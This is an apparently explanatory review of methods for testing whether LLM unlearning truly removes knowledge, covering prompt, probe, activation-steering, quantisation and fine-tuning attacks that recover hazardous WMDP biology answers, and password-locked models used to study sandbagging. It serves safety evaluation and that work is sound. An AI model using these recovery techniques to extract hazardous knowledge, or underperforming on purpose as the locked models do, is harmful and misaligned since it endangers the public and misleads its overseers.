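In a test of the procedure, a model received hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. The procedure identified the persona in every run, although most of the resulting changes were easy to detect.

They then applied it to a version of Llama-2-7B that earlier researchers had edited to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions based on prompts about personality and values passed the test. On prompts that asked the models to complete factual text, about 10 of 50 passed. The edited model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or made factual errors. The effect was small. The average AUC was 0.59, which means the second model would rank a pair of replies correctly only about 59% of the time.

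Pope and colleagues changed ten facts in Llama-3-8B with ROME, which alters weights directly to replace one fact with another. The edited model often wrote about politics in Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, even when the prompt was about entertainers. One of the ten edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard personality test that measures only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had shown almost no change.

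The procedure costs about $0.09 per description, or roughly $18 for all 200 in one of these comparisons. Its findings depend on the prompts, and it can miss rare failures. A description that passes helps tell the models apart but may not be accurate in every detail. Because the procedure compares models before and after an edit, a developer should also run it on a sham edit to see which differences any fine-tuning would cause.

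Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, look for side effects in the models' activations instead. They run the base and edited models on the same general text and train a small network to find features that are stronger in one model than in the other. A language model then describes these features. For three models edited with RMU, the descriptions predicted with 92% to 98% accuracy which MMLU subjects had lower scores after editing. Because the check used MMLU subjects, it doesn't show how well the method finds damage that no benchmark covers.

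### Picking the best version on the test

Developers often save several versions of a model during an edit, or try several settings, and report the best one. If they choose it using the same test they report, as Che and colleagues did with their eight versions per method, part of the result is luck.

Suppose all eight versions have a true accuracy of 30%. On 1,273 questions, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the eight results were independent, the lowest would on average be 1.4 standard errors, or about 1.8 points, below the true accuracy. On a test with 100 questions, it would be about 6.5 points below. Versions saved from one training run make many of the same mistakes, so the real bias is probably smaller.

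The bias grows with the number of attempts. Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 trials per method, and the lowest of 27 independent results would be about two standard errors too low. They also found that the rule for choosing among trials could substantially change the methods' ranking.

The choice of saved version also affects how much collateral damage a method seems to do. In tests by Rinberg and colleagues, RMU's accuracy fell steadily from one saved version to the next, while ELM's dropped sharply and then partly recovered. A developer can avoid selection bias by using half of the questions to choose a version and reporting its score on the other half.

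## Which tests find ability that ordinary questions miss?

### Why a low score is only a lower bound

A model that fails to answer a question may still be able to answer it when asked differently. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on representative inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the capability itself. For example, asking the model to translate French words like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt isn't.

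Prompting can't show that a capability is absent, because the prompt that works may be one that nobody tried. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A model's score is therefore a lower bound on its ability, and a stronger test can raise the estimate but not lower it. This holds only if the test doesn't give away the answers or teach them.

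Elicitation means trying to get a model to show the most it can do. Anyone with a chat window can reword a question, but changing a model's activations or training it further requires much deeper access.

### Rewording, translating and asking again

If a model fails a question but answers a reworded version, the edit suppressed only one wording, and ordinary users can still get the fact. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tests for this by using nine paraphrases of each question, adding unrelated questions in front, and scoring the model on its most revealing answer. This raised measured accuracy on the forget set by 6% to 28% for models edited with various methods, but also by 17% for the base model.

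The base model's rise matters because extra attempts help any model. On a four-option test, a model that guessed independently on each of nine paraphrases would have a 92% chance of being right at least once. Testing a retain-only model on the same paraphrases would show how much of the rise is luck.

Testers can also ask the same question repeatedly. Most tests take the model's most likely token at each step, so an answer with a 5% probability never appears. If the tester instead samples answers at random according to their probabilities, that answer has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 64 tries. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes this kind of sampling in its recovery tests.

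Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, measured leakage on TOFU from single answers and then over 64 samples, on a scale from 0 to 100. Leakage rose from 26.7 to 84.3 for the unedited model and from 18.6 to 75.9 for a model edited with NPO. The gap between them stayed at about 8 points, so sampling revealed little that NPO in particular had hidden. For a model edited with RMU, leakage rose from 17.4 to 96.7, higher than the unedited model's 84.3.

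Translating the questions reveals larger gaps. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers 174 combinations of language and script. After unlearning in one language, fewer than 20% of the other routes to the knowledge were closed as fully as the one used for unlearning. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that forgetting spreads unevenly across languages, depending on how closely they are related, which scripts they use, and how much of each the model saw in its original training. A failure in Swahili may only mean that the model is bad at Swahili, so the tester needs the base model's Swahili score for comparison.

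### Optimised prompts

An optimised prompt comes from an automated search for text that makes the model answer correctly. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) ran three such attacks on edited models. One uses the model's weights to choose tokens, and the other two use only conversation. The researchers also wrote 100 safe questions on subjects close to the hazardous ones. The table gives their biology results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the base model. OrthoGrad adjusts each forgetting step to interfere less with the retain set.

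| Model | Hazardous questions | After the best attack | Safe neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69 | not reported | 100 |
| RMU | 25 | 28 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 26 | 60 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27 | 62 | 38 |
| NPO | 29 | 54 | 36 |
| ELM | 33 | 49 | 48 |

Models unlearned with RMU and SimNPO look equally good on ordinary questions. Under attack, the SimNPO model recovered most of its lost score and the RMU model hardly any. But this RMU model also scored close to chance on safe biology questions, and its MMLU score had fallen from 60% to 40%. When an attack recovers little from a model this damaged, that is poor evidence that unlearning removed hazardous knowledge in particular.

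The failure of one attack is also weak evidence that others will fail. Against OrthoGrad, the weight-based search reached 62% while both conversational attacks stayed at 25%. Against ELM on Zephyr-7B, a conversational attack reached 54% and the search 49%. Placing ordinary biology questions and their answers before the hazardous question raised that model's score from 27% to 56%.

A successful attack also needs checking, because its prompts may have supplied the answers. Diamant and colleagues dropped one attack, in which a second language model writes the prompts, for this reason. One question asked which substance isn't in common whooping cough vaccines, and the prompt just before it gave the answer. They could remove blatant cases, but not subtler hints. Che and colleagues avoided the problem by searching for a single prompt that would help on every question, which leaves little room for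 answers to particular ones. Even so, their best prompt raised the unedited model's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75, so a rise of a few points in an edited model doesn't necessarily mean that the edit had hidden anything.

### Reading the activations

A probe is a small model that a tester trains to predict the answer from another model's activations. If it succeeds on new questions, the information may be present inside the model even though the output doesn't reveal it. Reisizadeh and colleagues explain how this can happen in the last layer, which turns the activations r into a raw score for every token:

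scores = W·r + b

W and b are that layer's weights. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so they stay the same if moving r in some direction adds the same amount to every token's score. This means r can encode a fact along that direction without affecting what the model writes.

To look for such facts, they trained a probe, which is a new output layer, on the activations at each layer of the edited model. They used 80% of the forget-set questions for training and the other 20% for testing. One question, drawn from BBC news, asked what year a television presenter hosted a party. A model edited with NPO answered 2004, but the probe on an earlier layer gave the correct year, 2005. They found similar leakage for most methods on three benchmarks. On WMDP, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score of the methods compared, but the probes recovered more from it than from NPO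 or SimNPO.

These probes might score well even if the model no longer holds the facts. An output layer for a 7-billion-parameter model has more than 100 million weights, so the probe might learn typical answers from its own training questions. Training the same probe on a retain-only model would show how well it can score without the facts.

Probes can also miss knowledge that fine-tuning finds. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares edited models with a model that never learned the facts and with models in which the facts are known to be present but suppressed. A score of 0 matches the model that never learned the facts, and 1 matches a model in which they are present and not suppressed. The table gives the results for linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, and for relearning, in which the model is trained on half of the forgotten subjects and tested on the other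 half.

| Model | Linear probe, at one middle layer | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Facts suppressed | 0.78 to 1.00 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
| NPO | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.70 to 0.84 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 3.2 |

The probes indicated that NPO and RMU had removed the facts, but the RMU model relearned them faster than the model that gave them when asked.

The likely reason is that a probe can use only what the model computes when it processes a question, while fine-tuning changes that computation. A model may need several steps to recall a fact. If an edit disrupts an early step, the later weights that hold the fact never receive the right input, and the answer doesn't appear in the activations. A little training can repair the early step so that the later weights work again. A linear probe can also miss information that the activations encode nonlinearly.

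### Changing the activations

A tester can alter a model's activations while it runs instead of reading them. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) describes work in which Arditi and Chughtai removed a single direction from all of an RMU model's intermediate activations and recovered a significant fraction of the original knowledge. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, shifting activations along a single direction restored forgotten knowledge across languages.

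A success here is strong evidence that the knowledge remained, because the tester applies the same change to every question. That change can't contain the individual answers, so they must come from the weights. A failure is much weaker evidence, since the tester may have picked the wrong direction, layer or size of change.

### Pruning and lower precision

Pruning and quantisation, two common ways of making a model cheaper to run, also work as tests. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, and quantisation rounds all the weights to a small number of values. Neither involves training on the unlearned material. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, pruning tended to succeed on the same models as the simpler prompt attacks.

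In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) rounded the weights of models edited to forget the Harry Potter novels. They gave each model the start of a passage and scored, from 0 to 100, how much of the real continuation it reproduced. The edited models in the table were trained with a retain term, which kept their predictions on other text close to the original model's.

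| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retain-only | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain term | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding to 4 bits raised the gradient-ascent model's score by 62.6 points and lowered the retain-only model's by 0.7, so the two changes differed by 63.3 points. At full precision, the models edited by all the methods with a retain term kept on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and at 4 bits they kept 83%.

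The explanation lies in how little these edits change the weights. With N bits, the gap between neighbouring rounded values is

step = (largest weight) / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 200, the rounding step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If an edit moves a weight from 3 to 4, both values round to 0 at 4 bits, which erases the edit. At 8 bits they round to about 3.1 and 4.7, so the edit remains. Developers keep their changes small to protect the model's other abilities, which makes the changes easier to erase by rounding.

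Rounding adds no information about the novels, so the recovered text must already have been in the edited weights. Passing the test shows only that the edit moved the weights far enough to survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues proposed such an edit, SURE, which makes larger changes to selected parts of the model. With SURE, the score for gradient ascent stayed at about 16 after rounding to 4 bits. But when Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a SURE model further on a small part of the forget set, in this case news articles, its score for reproducing them rose from 0.0 to 39.5, compared with 56.3 for the unedited model.

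Later work confirms the problem and shows that developers can avoid it. In *DurableUn* (2026), gradient difference produced the most forgetting of seven methods at full precision, but that forgetting was the most fragile at 4 bits, while accuracy on retained material barely changed. *KUDA* (2026) and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) present methods whose forgetting largely survives 4-bit rounding.

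### Brief fine-tuning

In the broadest comparison of these tests, Che and colleagues tried eleven attacks on 65 edited versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight versions came from each of their eight unlearning methods, and one was already public. Five attacks search for or write prompts. Of the other six, which change the model, two alter its activations or its internal representation of the input, one prunes it, and three train it further on ordinary text or biology papers.

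The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the version of each method with the best unlearning score.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack that changes the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
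| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Prompts recovered little of the lost score from most of the models, but changing the models themselves recovered most of it in seven of the eight. ELM returned to 0.71, the same score the unedited model reached after the strongest attack of this kind on it. Only TAR resisted, scoring 0.36, but it could barely write fluently, so its resistance has little practical value.

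The fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. The training text doesn't have to be about biology. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), training on general web pages restored roughly the original performance on hazardous biology, in most cases within 100 steps.

The attacks also overlapped. Che and colleagues compared how much each attack raised each model's score and found that three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation. A tester with limited time should therefore pick attacks from different families instead of adding a sixth prompt search. The 65 models all came from one base model, and most were successive versions from the same few training runs, so the 89% figure could be quite different for other models.

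Fine-tuning can also help estimate how much ability future prompt attacks might recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much ability as the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a private prompt attack on 60 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute supplied that attack, and most of the team could not see it. A developer who serves a model only through a chat window can therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what users might someday extract. On the unedited model, however, the best prompt reached 0.75 and the best change to the model only 0.71, so the estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit.

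Feng and colleagues found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) that a model that recovers its multiple-choice score may still fail to write out the answers. Further training raised an RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy from 31% to 48%, close to the original 52%. Its written answers scored only 2.2, compared with 1.9 before the training and 5.9 for the original model, and most of them repeated a single token. When the researchers reset the weights that RMU had corrupted and then trained the model, the written answers scored 4.8, though multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40%.

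If brief fine-tuning fails to recover an ability, more steps, other data or a different learning rate might still have worked. Success is also hard to interpret, because training on biology papers might teach the model some of the answers as well as reveal ones it already knew.

### Testing the tests on password-locked models

With an unlearned model, a tester who recovers nothing can't tell whether the knowledge is gone or the test is too weak. Greenblatt and colleagues addressed this by building models whose hidden ability they could measure. A password-locked model performs well when a certain code word appears in the prompt, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. The tester tries to bring out the ability without the password and calculates

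recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

For example, if a model solves 10% of problems when locked and 60% with the password, a method that gets it to 50% has a recovery of 80%.

Researchers trained models to hide their ability in programming, mathematics, criticising code and answering MMLU questions unless the prompt contained a password. When the task required long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

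The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers trained the locked model on examples from a weaker model, Llama-7B, it performed worse than it did with the password, however many examples they used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of showing them, recovered most of the ability in programming but did worse in mathematics. The locked model was imitating a model so poor at mathematics that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. These limits are a concern for testers of very capable models, who may have no expert examples to train on.

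Password-locked models can also show when a test has failed for technical reasons. Hofstätter and colleagues concluded in 2025 that changing activations does not unlock such models, but Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found a change that does. They took the direction v in which a model's activations differ between locked and unlocked answers, and replaced the activations h with

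h′ = h − (h·v)v + t·v

This replaces the component of h along v with t, the value typical of unlocked answers. On eleven models, it recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. In one model examined closely, the lock opened abruptly about 61% of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one. Smaller changes had almost no effect, which explains the earlier failures. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also reports opening locks by changing activations alone.

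The method needs a few examples of the model answering at its best. Le and colleagues could get these by using the password, but a tester who only suspects hidden ability may have none. The method also failed on models locked with representation rerouting, although Che and colleagues brought a rerouted model's biology score from 0.26 back to 0.66 by changing the model.

Ability hidden behind a password lock is probably easier to recover than ability hidden in other ways. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models trained to be locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that it may be harder to elicit ability from models that underperform because of their own goals than from password-locked ones. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and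 colleagues, 2026) found that further training easily unlocks password-locked models, and argues that success against such a model is better evidence of a weak lock than of a strong test.

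## When ability returns after further training, was it hidden or taught again?

Further training can raise an edited model's score by undoing whatever stopped the model from using knowledge it still had, or by teaching it the answers. The score alone doesn't show which happened.

### Recovery after a few examples

The best-known case comes from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions, and RMU lowered this to 29.9%. When the researchers fine-tuned the edited model on five samples from the forget set, its score went back up to 62.4%. Ten samples from the retain set, which covers general biology, worked almost as well and brought it to 61.6%. (Feng and colleagues describe the five samples as coming from the retain set, but they came from the forget set.)

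The rise from 29.9% to 61.6% is about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273. The ten retain-set samples were passages of text, not exam questions, and the researchers used at most 1,024 tokens of each. Ten passages of general biology can hardly contain 400 answers about pathogens and toxins.

The researchers also recovered the score without any training. At each layer, they took the average difference between the edited and base models' activations on hazardous questions, and removed that direction from the edited model's activations. Accuracy rose to 64.7%. Because they used the base model to find these directions, the directions might have carried some of its knowledge into the edited model. But directions found without the base model still gave accuracies of 52.5% and 54.6%.

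Most of the knowledge was therefore probably still in the weights. But some of the recovered score may not reflect hazardous knowledge, because RMU may also have suppressed some models' ability to pick WMDP answers from the options alone.

A model edited with NPO recovered less, reaching 52.7% after ten retain-set samples. The paper treats this as a sign of deeper unlearning. But the NPO model was trained on multiple-choice questions instead of passages, and the edit had already lowered its MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU. Either difference could have affected how quickly it recovered.

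### Training on some facts and testing on others

A cleaner test would be to train the model on material that can't contain the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed such a test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, starting from a strict definition of removal.

Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Now imagine a world where it is 1949, in which a developer trains the same model and applies the same edit. If the edit removes the fact, nobody could tell from the edited weights which world they came from. The weights might still differ, but only because training involves chance. In symbols, the condition is

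I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after the edit. I is mutual information, the average number of bits of information the weights give about the answer. The definition works only for facts that nobody could infer from other knowledge. For example, a model that was never trained on the founding date can still rule out a date a million years ago.

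Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly:

1. They collect facts that don't help to predict one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. They make a model unlearn all of them.
3. They split the facts into two sets, T and V.
4. They train the edited model on T.
5. They test it on V.

Training on one set of facts, T, can't teach the facts in a held-out set, V, because the facts are independent. But if unlearning hid all the facts in the same way, training that exposes T should expose V as well. Independent facts also let testers train for as long as they like, whereas retraining on part of an ordinary forget set has to be kept short in case it teaches the test answers.

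The experiments used Llama-3-8B and four sets of facts, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. The model had learned three of the sets in its original training: years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP. The fourth set was random birthdays for invented people, which the researchers taught the model by fine-tuning. For MMLU, T and V came from different subject areas. Many WMDP questions shared a template or relied on the same fact, so the researchers kept only 785 of the 3,260 to make them independent.

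The researchers tried three edits: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They tuned each one to lower accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. They then calculated

recovery rate = (edited model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (base model's accuracy on V after training on T)

The base model gets the same training because practice with the question format might help any model.

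For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, training on T still restored most of the accuracy on the forgotten years. For the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%.

These rates count lucky guesses as recovery. Suppose the base model scores 60% on V after training. A recovery rate of 88% then means the edited model scores 52.8%. Guessing alone would give 25%. Subtracting that from both scores lowers the recovery rate to 27.8/35, or 79%, so most of the knowledge has still come back.

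The correction matters more for the birthdays. Deeb and Roger also took a model that had never learned any of the birthdays and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%. If the base model scored 95%, this model's recovery rate would be 33%, so a rate just below 35% is about what complete removal would produce.

The never-taught model's 31.2% is slightly above guessing, but it is the highest score from the researchers' standard procedure, which tried six learning rates and checked the score after each of six passes through T. Even with two different splits, they estimated a margin of error of up to 5.5 points, so the best of many attempts could easily reach 31% by luck.

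Such a result can be fragile. In an earlier version of the study, a few invented people accidentally shared a name but had different birthdays, and training on T brought back the forgotten birthdays. After a reviewer asked about the duplicate names, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

The contrast between birthdays and older facts supports the suspicion that newly taught facts, such as those in TOFU, are easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. But only one dataset contained newly taught facts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

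### Can the test supply the answers?

Feng and colleagues argue that many tests meant to recover hidden knowledge instead teach it to the model. Part of their evidence is the TOFU experiment in which Phi-1.5 improved on questions about authors it had never been trained on. Random birthdays contain few of the patterns that made that improvement possible, which may be why the model that never learned the birthdays improved so little.

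They make a similar argument about optimised prompts. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a prefix of about 100 tokens raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%. Each token is one of about 32,000, so the prefix can hold

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

An answer with four options takes two bits, so a list of correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions takes

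1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

The prefix is therefore long enough to contain the answers. The true requirement is even lower, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. By a standard result in information theory, about 380 bits would be enough for 55% accuracy.

But this calculation shows only that the answers would fit in the prefix. The search would still have had to put them there, and the researchers ran it on just six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. The search also pushed the edited model's activations towards those of the base model, which could answer the other questions, but only on those six questions. The edited model would then need a way to decode a list of answers packed into 100 tokens, and nobody had trained it to do that. It is much more likely that the prefix stopped RMU from scrambling the activations.

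Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is harder to dismiss. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small unedited model, on the WMDP biology test until the copy had memorised the questions. They then used the copy and seven of the questions to find a prefix that, when placed before every question, raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

They conclude that the prefix injected knowledge. But the rise was about 177 questions, and the search used the answers to only seven. The prefix may instead have helped a weak model use what it already knew, for instance by reducing its bias towards one answer letter. A researcher could separate these explanations by repeating the search with questions about invented facts. If scores rose on invented facts not used in the search, the model's existing knowledge couldn't explain the rise.

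An unedited model gained 14 points, so the RMU model's 24-point rise needs to be compared with the score of unedited Zephyr-7B given the same prefix, but that comparison is missing.

In a soft prompt attack, the prompt clearly does supply the answer. The attacker feeds the model lists of numbers, called soft tokens, in place of extra words, and adjusts the numbers until the model produces a chosen text. The attacker therefore has to know that text already. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted how many soft tokens it took to extract answers about the authors described in TOFU from three kinds of Llama-2 model.

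| Model | Average number of soft tokens |
|---|---|
| Never taught the authors | 3.07 |
| Taught the authors | 2.95 |
| Taught, then edited with one of seven unlearning methods | 3.06 to 3.40 |

The attack extracted facts about invented people just as easily from a model that had never been trained on them, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues then tried strings of random characters. One soft token could force a model to produce a string of 150 characters, and ten could force more than 400. The 150-character string carries nearly 1,000 bits of information, and no model had stored it, so it must have come from the prompt.

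Recovery is good evidence of remaining knowledge only on questions whose answers the tester never used, which is why Deeb and Roger keep V out of training. The soft-prompt attacker does not meet this condition, because it tunes a new prompt for every question using that question's answer. The 100-token prefix is better evidence because it came from six questions and worked on hundreds of others.

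Feng and colleagues recommend that testers work within a fixed budget and report how much information an attack could inject. Counting the bits in the prompt would be too strict, since even a harmless paragraph has room for hundreds of answers. The number of test answers that the search or training used is a better measure.

### Which harmless text restores the answers?

Training on text that contains none of the forgotten facts often brings them back, as the ten passages of general biology did. Researchers call this benign relearning. It matters to developers because a customer could undo the edit by accident while fine-tuning the model for another purpose.

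In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested whether the subject of the text used for further training matters. They made models unlearn Harry Potter, hazardous knowledge from WMDP, or facts about famous people, then trained them on texts at three distances from the unlearned subject. For Harry Potter, the close text described the character, the middle text was about wizards and magic in general, and the distant text was Lorem ipsum, a mock-Latin filler. The table shows how much of the base model's wording reappeared in the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

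| Method and subject | Before | Close text | Middle text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| NPO, WMDP | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| NPO, famous people | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that training on text recovers more forgotten knowledge the closer the text is to the forgotten subject. The last row doesn't fit that conclusion well, because the middle text, about car brands, worked as well as text about films and celebrities.

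The filler's effect on WMDP is also odd, because mock Latin contains no information about pathogens. The measure may explain this, since it counts shared wording and the model's answers to these questions were badly garbled after NPO. Any training that made its writing more normal could raise the overlap a little without restoring any facts.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic problem with comparing the three texts. They differed in length, and each model went through its text once, so models with longer texts received more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the ranking depended on when the researchers measured recovery. In one WMDP experiment, the middle text overtook the close text after two steps.

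Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiments with the same number of training steps for every text and recorded the best score at any step. Most of the close text's advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the filler did about as well as the other two texts.

They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more than their subject, and tested this on TOFU. They took a Llama-2 model that knew all 200 invented authors and made it forget ten. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given a birthplace and date of birth. The correct answer to one, for example, is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They then trained the edited model on one of two sets:

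- **Same subject:** other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born.
- **Same form:** questions asking for the full names of authors the model was supposed to remember.

They measured the similarity of two sentences as

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the same-subject set.

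Relearning on the same-form set restored more names than relearning on the same-subject set after all three unlearning methods. For example, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-form set began to restore names within a few steps of relearning, while the same-subject set restored none however long relearning lasted. Phi-1.5, a smaller model, also recovered names when trained on the same-form set.

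The likely reason is that unlearning mostly suppressed the stock phrase that answers tend to begin with, such as "The full name of the author is", rather than the name that follows. Yoon and colleagues found that as unlearning went on, the model's loss rose faster on the stock phrase than on the name. The model had largely stopped producing the sentence in which the name would appear. Training on other authors' names restored that sentence, and the model then gave the forgotten name again.

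If this is right, varying the wording of the forget set should help, and it did. Paraphrasing the questions with GPT-4o lowered their average similarity to the same-form set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, training on the same-form set no longer restored any names.

Sentence form explains the TOFU results better than the BLUR ones. For Harry Potter, the three texts had similarities of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 to the test questions. These values fit the finding that all three texts worked about equally well, but they are too close to test the explanation much. Feng and colleagues offer some independent support, having found that relearning tended to need fewer samples when its material had the same format as the unlearning material.

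A tester who retrains the model only on text about the forgotten subject could therefore miss knowledge that differently worded text would bring back. Trying both kinds of text, with the same number of training steps for each, is safer.

### Subtracting what a never-taught model gains

The same-subject set is flawed as harmless text because it contains the names of the forgotten authors. Yoon and colleagues checked whether this mattered by training a retain-only model on both sets. That model had learned about the other 190 authors but not these ten. It produced none of the ten names before training or at any of four checks over 47 steps. The names that the edited models recovered must therefore have come from their own weights.

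That check is half of a difference-in-differences. The full version compares how much two models gain from the same relearning:

relearning contrast = (E_after − E_before) − (N_after − N_before)

One test compares the edited model with a model that never learned the held-out facts. Both models train on the same set of other facts for the same number of steps. The never-taught model's gain in accuracy on the held-out facts shows what the training teaches by itself, including question formats and regularities in the answers. A larger gain in the edited model suggests that the edit did not fully remove the held-out facts.

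The table gives an invented example.

| Model | Before relearning | After relearning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 30% | 62% | 32 points |
| Never taught | 28% | 36% | 8 points |
| Base | 70% | 72% | 2 points |

The edited model gained 32 points and the never-taught model gained 8, a contrast of 24 points. If the never-taught model had gained 30 points, the contrast would be only 2, and the edited model's recovery would provide almost no evidence about whether it had hidden knowledge.

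The base model's score lets us estimate how much of the original knowledge came back. After relearning, the base model is 72 − 36 = 36 points ahead of the never-taught one, and the edited model is 62 − 36 = 26 points ahead. About 72% (26/36) of the base model's advantage has returned. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would be 62/72, or 86%, because it also counts what a model could score without the knowledge.

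The contrast can mislead if the edit damaged the model's writing. Suppose the models must write out their answers and the edited one scores 5% because it produces gibberish. Relearning repairs its writing and raises its score to 20%. The never-taught model writes normally and goes from 15% to 20%. The edited model gains 15 points and the never-taught model gains 5, so the contrast is 10 points, even though both end at 20% and the edited model has shown no extra knowledge.

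A developer can prevent this by applying the same edit to the never-taught model before relearning. If the edit damages both models equally, repairing the damage adds the same amount to both gains. Comparing the models' final scores is a check that takes less work.

Like any retain-only model, the never-taught model is easy to make for invented facts but not for hazardous knowledge. A tester can instead use one model and two sets of facts, following Yang and Yeung, by adding questions about invented facts to V and subtracting the gain on those from the gain on the real ones. This controls for practice with the format, but not for clues that make real answers easier to guess than invented ones.

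### Broad skills and separately hidden facts

The test requires facts that are independent of each other, and many dangerous abilities don't consist of such facts. Deeb and Roger give programming as an example. If a tester trains an edited model on some programming exercises and tests it on others, the training teaches the skill itself, because both sets use loops and functions.

Subtracting the gain of a model that was never taught the skill only partly shows whether the edited model had kept it. Suppose both models start at 10% and score 60% after 500 exercises. The edited model may have had no hidden skill, or the exercises may have been enough to teach any model, hiding any head start. A difference is more likely to show early in training. If the edited model reaches 50% after ten exercises and the never-taught model needs 300, the edited model probably kept much of the skill.

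Deeb and Roger object that relearning speed has no reliable baseline, since nobody knows how many steps would prove that knowledge was hidden. A model that was never taught the knowledge would supply that baseline, but it would be very hard to build one for a broad skill. For example, a model that had never seen any code would also differ from the edited model in mathematics, logic and much else that affects how fast it learns.

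The test could also miss facts that an edit hides separately. It relies on T and V being hidden in the same way, so that restoring T also restores V. If the edit blocked each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might restore only the facts in T. The edited model would then gain no more on V than the never-taught model, and the contrast would be zero even though all of V was still in the weights.

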